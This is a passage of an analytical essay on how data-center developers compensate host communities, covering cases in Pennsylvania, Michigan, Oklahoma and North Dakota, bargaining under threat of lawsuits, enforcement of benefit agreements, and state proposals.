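Compensating a facility's near neighbors, as O'Hare proposed, would strain the developer much less here than usual. A fund of 3 percent of the purchase price, about $42 million, would give 1,000 remaining households $42,000 each. It would also address a complaint unrelated to AI, that people on one side of the road became rich while those on the other side were left with a view of the data center.

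Residents who stay also lose the neighbors who sold. At a rally in Harrisburg, Vinatieri described a stretch along the Susquehanna River where a project had bought out 96 landowners, leaving boarded windows, an empty swing set and, in one house, a note recounting 55 years of memories. The sellers may have been glad to go, but each sale made the road a little worse for those who remained, and a buyer and seller have no reason to account for that loss in their contract.

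Ginny Marcille-Kerslake, the Food & Water Watch organizer who raised the zoning point in Hazle, visited Ashburn, Virginia, and described an unrelenting hum from hundreds of facilities already built there. Neighbors of a finished data center can no longer withhold approval, so the owner has little reason to pay them or buy their homes unless a contract or a nuisance lawsuit gives them a claim.

### Settling under the threat of a lawsuit

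Saline Township, Michigan, voted in 2025 to block a data center that is now part of Project Stargate, OpenAI's building program. The developer sued over the zoning decision, and the township settled. According to Hoplamazian, officials negotiated a few million dollars in the settlement for emergency services, farmland preservation and other local purposes. The $43 billion, 2.2-million-square-foot data center went ahead.

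On November 17, 2026, the borough council of Olyphant, in Lackawanna County, Pennsylvania, voted 5-2 to settle with the data center developer ERCOR Triboro and accept a community benefits agreement worth $101 million. Residents had urged the council to refuse (Bolus, 2026, *Olyphant Council sides with data center developer over pleas from residents*).

A lawsuit changes the payment a town can negotiate because it makes the town's right to refuse uncertain. Suppose a data center is worth $60 million to its developer and would do $20 million of harm to the town. If the town's right to refuse is secure, any payment between $20 million and $60 million leaves both sides better off. Now suppose the developer can sue, with a 60 percent chance of winning permission to build without paying anything, and a lawsuit would cost each side $1 million in legal fees.

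| | Town | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected result of going to court | −$13 million | +$35 million |
| Result of settling for a payment P | P − $20 million | $60 million − P |
| Settling is better if | P is above $7 million | P is below $25 million |

The range of possible payments falls from $20–60 million to $7–25 million. A town might reasonably settle for $10 million, since the alternative is worse on average, and still end up $10 million poorer than if nobody had proposed the data center. The council can truthfully say it got the best deal available, but residents who thought the town had already said no will see officials taking money to change their minds.

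In Hazle, by contrast, the judge ruled against the developer, and the developer raised its offer. The neighbors Farnsworth studied were individuals who had come to hate each other, and they never bargained after a court ruled. A township board and a company's lawyers can settle without forgiving each other, though the residents the board represents may be more like Farnsworth's neighbors.

Olyphant's agreement leaves out the Mid Valley School District. The borough could hold up the project, but for the purposes of the settlement the school district could not. Google's project in Osage County, Oklahoma, is a clearer example. The company offered the county a few hundred thousand dollars a year in place of taxes, and when the commissioners pushed back, it excluded the county from the tax agreement. It could do so because the city of Sand Springs had annexed the land and was willing to make a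 deal, so the commissioners no longer held the right they were bargaining with.

### Swimming pools, bonuses and a fire truck's worth of cash

The city of Saline has a separate government from Saline Township, and it got the better-known gift. Once it was clear the data center would be built, the mayor, Brian Marl, invited the companies to lunch and showed them the city's recreation center, which needed work. On the Friday before the groundbreaking, the companies called to offer $10 million. The city is getting new locker rooms, a waterfall and a lazy river.

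The companies were buying goodwill, and Marl doubts that they got much. He told Hoplamazian that the gift was not "game-changing" for how people felt about the data center, and he was still meeting residents who wanted to stop it. The gift was about 0.02 percent of the cost of the building. It also did nothing about the residents' objections. For example, a waterfall does not address fears about the water supply.

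Meta, which is building a data center in Richland Parish, Louisiana, gave teachers there $50,000 bonuses, Hoplamazian reports. Each bonus was five times what NorthPoint has offered a Hazle household, but it went to one occupation, chosen because it is useful and popular rather than because its members are exposed to noise or traffic. This may be a shrewd choice, because teachers are known and liked in a small place, and paying them also benefits families who don't receive a check. But the bonuses are close to random as compensation, since a teacher living thirty miles away would get $50,000 while a retired couple beside the site would get nothing.

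Compass Datacenters paid $15 million for an animal shelter in Ellis County, Texas, and a developer put about $15 million toward free public Wi-Fi and other projects in St. Louis. In Florida, the developers of Project Tango offered to hide the building behind a small forest of pines, palms and native shrubs, which is closer to mitigation, but the project still failed.

An offer to fund public services can also cause offense. The volunteer fire department in Osage County turned down $250,000 from Google, more than its annual budget, because of the community's concerns. Volunteers depend on their neighbors' trust in a way that a city government doesn't, so accepting the money might have done them more harm than good. Psychologists would nonetheless expect this kind of gift to be the safest, because a fire department protects everyone and no individual would have pocketed the money. A contractor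 for Google later asked Steve Talburt, a county commissioner, what the company could do to smooth things over, and offered money for schools or infrastructure. Talburt declined, saying, "Osage County is not going to sell out."

Talburt had also refused to sign Google's nondisclosure agreements. He might have accepted a larger offer made openly at the start. But by the time the contractor called, Google had asked him to keep secrets and then dropped the county from the tax deal, so he had little reason to trust the source of the new money.

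### What holds a developer to its promises

The agreement in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, was one of the first formal benefit agreements for an American data center. It requires the developers to use only clean energy, hire locally, publish yearly reports and pay $20 million into community development funds. Most of its terms concern how the data center will run, unlike the gifts in Saline and Louisiana. If the operator later buys power from a coal plant, the yearly report should reveal the breach, and the city can cite the contract.

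| Place | Who dealt with the developer | What the public gets | What holds the developer to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancaster | The city | $20 million, clean energy, local hiring, yearly reports | A formal agreement |
| Olyphant | The borough council, in a settlement | $101 million | A formal agreement |
| Saline Township | Township officials, after the developer sued | A few million dollars for local services | The settlement |
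| City of Saline | The mayor, informally | $10 million for a recreation center | Mainly the company's reputation |
| Hazle Township | No one; NorthPoint announced its terms | $165 million, if the project goes ahead | NorthPoint's public promise, so far |
| Ellendale, North Dakota | No one | Tax revenue | Tax law |

NorthPoint calls its promises "binding financial commitments." A contract with the township could make them binding, but a promise in a letter to residents is much weaker. Anti-bribery law makes a contract harder to write for the parts of the package that have little to do with the data center's effects, such as the police force.

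The value of these agreements depends on whether the developer honors them. Devashree Saha of the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organization, told Hoplamazian that evidence on whether they improve matters is mixed, especially in smaller towns. She said the two sides are rarely equals and community groups struggle to enforce a developer's commitments. If the company fails or sells the site, a town that has planned its budget around the payments can face a shortfall. Hazle's agreement, which promises $7 million a year for 15 years, carries this risk. If NorthPoint's successor stopped paying after year five, the township would have received a third of its $105 million and might have a police force it could no longer afford.

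Middlesex Township, also in Pennsylvania, approved a major project 2–0 in September despite opposition, with an agreement worth $14 million, according to WHP 580's *Middlesex Township Approves Major Data Center Project* (2026). The project is part of a complex of 16 buildings. Hazle has a $165 million offer for 15 buildings, and Olyphant settled for $101 million. The gaps may reflect differences in taxes, harm and building size, but it is just as likely that each place bargained without knowing what the others could get. A public list of such agreements would help small townships negotiate.

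Ellendale, a town of about 1,100 people, did not negotiate, which its mayor, Don Flaherty, admits could have been naive. Even so, Hoplamazian reports that Flaherty expects the town's tax base to grow from $3.5 million to $37 million within three years, and the town plans to upgrade its senior center and ambulance hall. Residents pay less for electricity because their utility earns more by selling power to the data center. The developer, Applied Digital, is helping to finance housing.

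Ellendale also has a constant hum at the edge of town, roads torn up by trucks, and about 2,600 construction workers. Some rents have doubled and driven families away. Homeowners benefit from the lower taxes and can sell to newcomers, while tenants may leave before the new senior center opens. There was no negotiation in which tenants could have been represented, but an agreement that paid only property owners, as the Danish wind law does, would also have excluded them.

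### Deals that residents took to court

A court can halt a project even after the developer has satisfied local officials. In Botetourt County, Virginia, a resident went to court over a Google project, claiming that county officials and the company's property developer had ignored the laws on open meetings and public records. In November 2026 a judge halted construction and ordered a public hearing (Dickens, 2026, *Judge halts Google data center construction in Botetourt County, orders public hearing*).

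Salem Township lost a similar case. Eight people without a lawyer complained that some members of the public were locked out of a planning commission meeting about the data center ordinance. A county judge ruled that the commission had violated the Sunshine Act, Pennsylvania's open-meetings law (Turner, 2026, *Residents win Sunshine Act case in data center hotbed*). The supervisors still enlarged the data center zone that October.

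The plaintiffs in these cases had to show that officials had skipped a step, not that the data center would harm them or that they had been paid too little. Paying every household does not fix a procedural error, and a single resident who refuses the money can still go to court. An open process is therefore valuable to a developer even if it changes no one's mind, since a year's delay on a large data center could easily cost more than a generous package of benefits.

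Secrecy also excludes people who might have had something to trade. In Kline Township, near Hazle, police escorted a man from a meeting about a proposed Amazon data center when he tried to speak during public comment, because a new rule let only residents speak and he lived half a mile outside the township. Lynn St. George, a resident, complained that much of the business was taking place behind closed doors. She said the country needs data centers, but she objects to where and how companies build them. A developer who consulted her in time could bargain with her about distance, noise or the choice of site.

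### Cases that don't make the news

Reporters tend to cover disputes. AFP's story on Hazle quotes opponents, and neither the developer nor township officials answered AFP's questions. The trade newsletter that covers the Salem sale is written for the energy industry and asked whether to "pop the champagne." Neither set out to measure opinion, and the two give very different impressions of what people in Luzerne County think of data center money.

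Places where a developer paid, the council approved and few people complained seldom get more than a paragraph of coverage, and neither do places where a company quietly dropped the idea after a first meeting, with or without an offer. Without a count for data centers like the one Kreider and colleagues made for wind projects, a reader cannot tell whether the reaction of Hazle's residents or that of Ellendale's mayor is more typical.

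Most of these cases are also unresolved. Hazle's checks depend on a project that has not been built, Salem's sale has not closed, and Saline's data center is still under construction. In Wolfenschiessen, a survey and a vote held a year apart had opposite results. Opinion in Hazle could shift in the same way once the letters are no longer a surprise, or harden if residents see the pause as a victory.

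### Proposals for paying host communities

In October 2026, President Trump said that data centers should pay local people to win their support (Collins, 2026, *Trump says data centers should pay locals to get them on side*). According to the article's headline, residents had called the last such offer, of $10,000, a bribe. Trump strongly backs data center construction and has criticized its opponents, so they have little reason to regard him as neutral. His proposal would also leave compensation voluntary, and in the English wind farm experiment, support clearly rose only when policy required payments.

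Vivek Ramaswamy, running for governor of Ohio, proposed free electricity for towns that host data centers. This is easier to defend than cash because it directly offsets a harm residents fear, higher electric bills. It is also cheap. For a town of 1,000 homes with bills of $150 a month, it would cost $1.8 million a year. But it would not help the utility's other customers, whose bills might still rise. Some proposals in Washington would address this by making developers obtain and pay for their own power. Others would tax data centers to prepare for job losses from AI, a harm that no host town can negotiate over.

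NorthPoint's promises show that a pledge about electricity can leave out some costs. In May the company said it could not control new power generation or the rules on utility rates, and it offered the $30 million fund to "bridge the gap." In June it said its arrangements with the utility would make the project pay for any transmission upgrades it needed. Those upgrades cover only the wires. If the data center's demand raises the price of the power itself, other customers will share that increase, and the $165 million package has no separate fund for it. Households could spend their $10,000 on electricity, but they would get the money only after the first building opened.

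Maryland's energy office, under Governor Wes Moore, took another approach and told counties to draw up "wish lists" for developers. If a county writes its list in advance, residents can debate it before there is a particular site to fight about, and every developer faces the same requests. The county is also less likely to be offered something like a pool just because its mayor impressed a developer. If the same list applies to every project, residents can infer little from an offer about how harmful that project is. The weakness of a wish list is that it draws attention to amenities the county lacks rather than to what the people nearest the site could lose.

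West Virginia has a more ambitious plan. It hopes to attract enough very large data centers to abolish its income tax. This would spread the gains across the state, while the noise would stay near the sites. A taxpayer a hundred miles away would have good reason to vote for the plan, like the households in the 900 distant homes in the earlier voting example. A household next to a site would get the same tax cut but would also have to live with the noise.

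Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, has proposed standards for responsible data center development, and NorthPoint says its project meets them. The standards are voluntary, and opponents think they were written to suit the companies. A bill by state senator Katie Muth would instead impose a three-year moratorium on all very large data centers that lack full approval, while the state and local governments write rules. Thirteen other states have similar bills. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, says a moratorium would signal to investors that Pennsylvania is closed for business.

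A temporary pause can help a community bargain and is less hostile to development than it sounds. Hazle Township gained time, a clearer right to refuse and an offer five times as large. The special permits that the Federation of American Scientists found in many new local ordinances offer similar advantages without stopping construction. A three-year statewide ban would go too far for this purpose, because it would block a data center even in a county that wanted one and had agreed on a price.

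None of this helps a town that signs a bad contract. Metzger of the Sabin Center sees the most promise in agreements that require companies to report their water and energy use, and Saha's warning about bankruptcy is a reason to ask for financial security as well. Hazle could ask NorthPoint to deposit two years of payments, $14 million, with a bank before construction starts. This would cost the company little if it intends to pay, so a refusal would give the township evidence about its intentions that open houses and letters can't provide.
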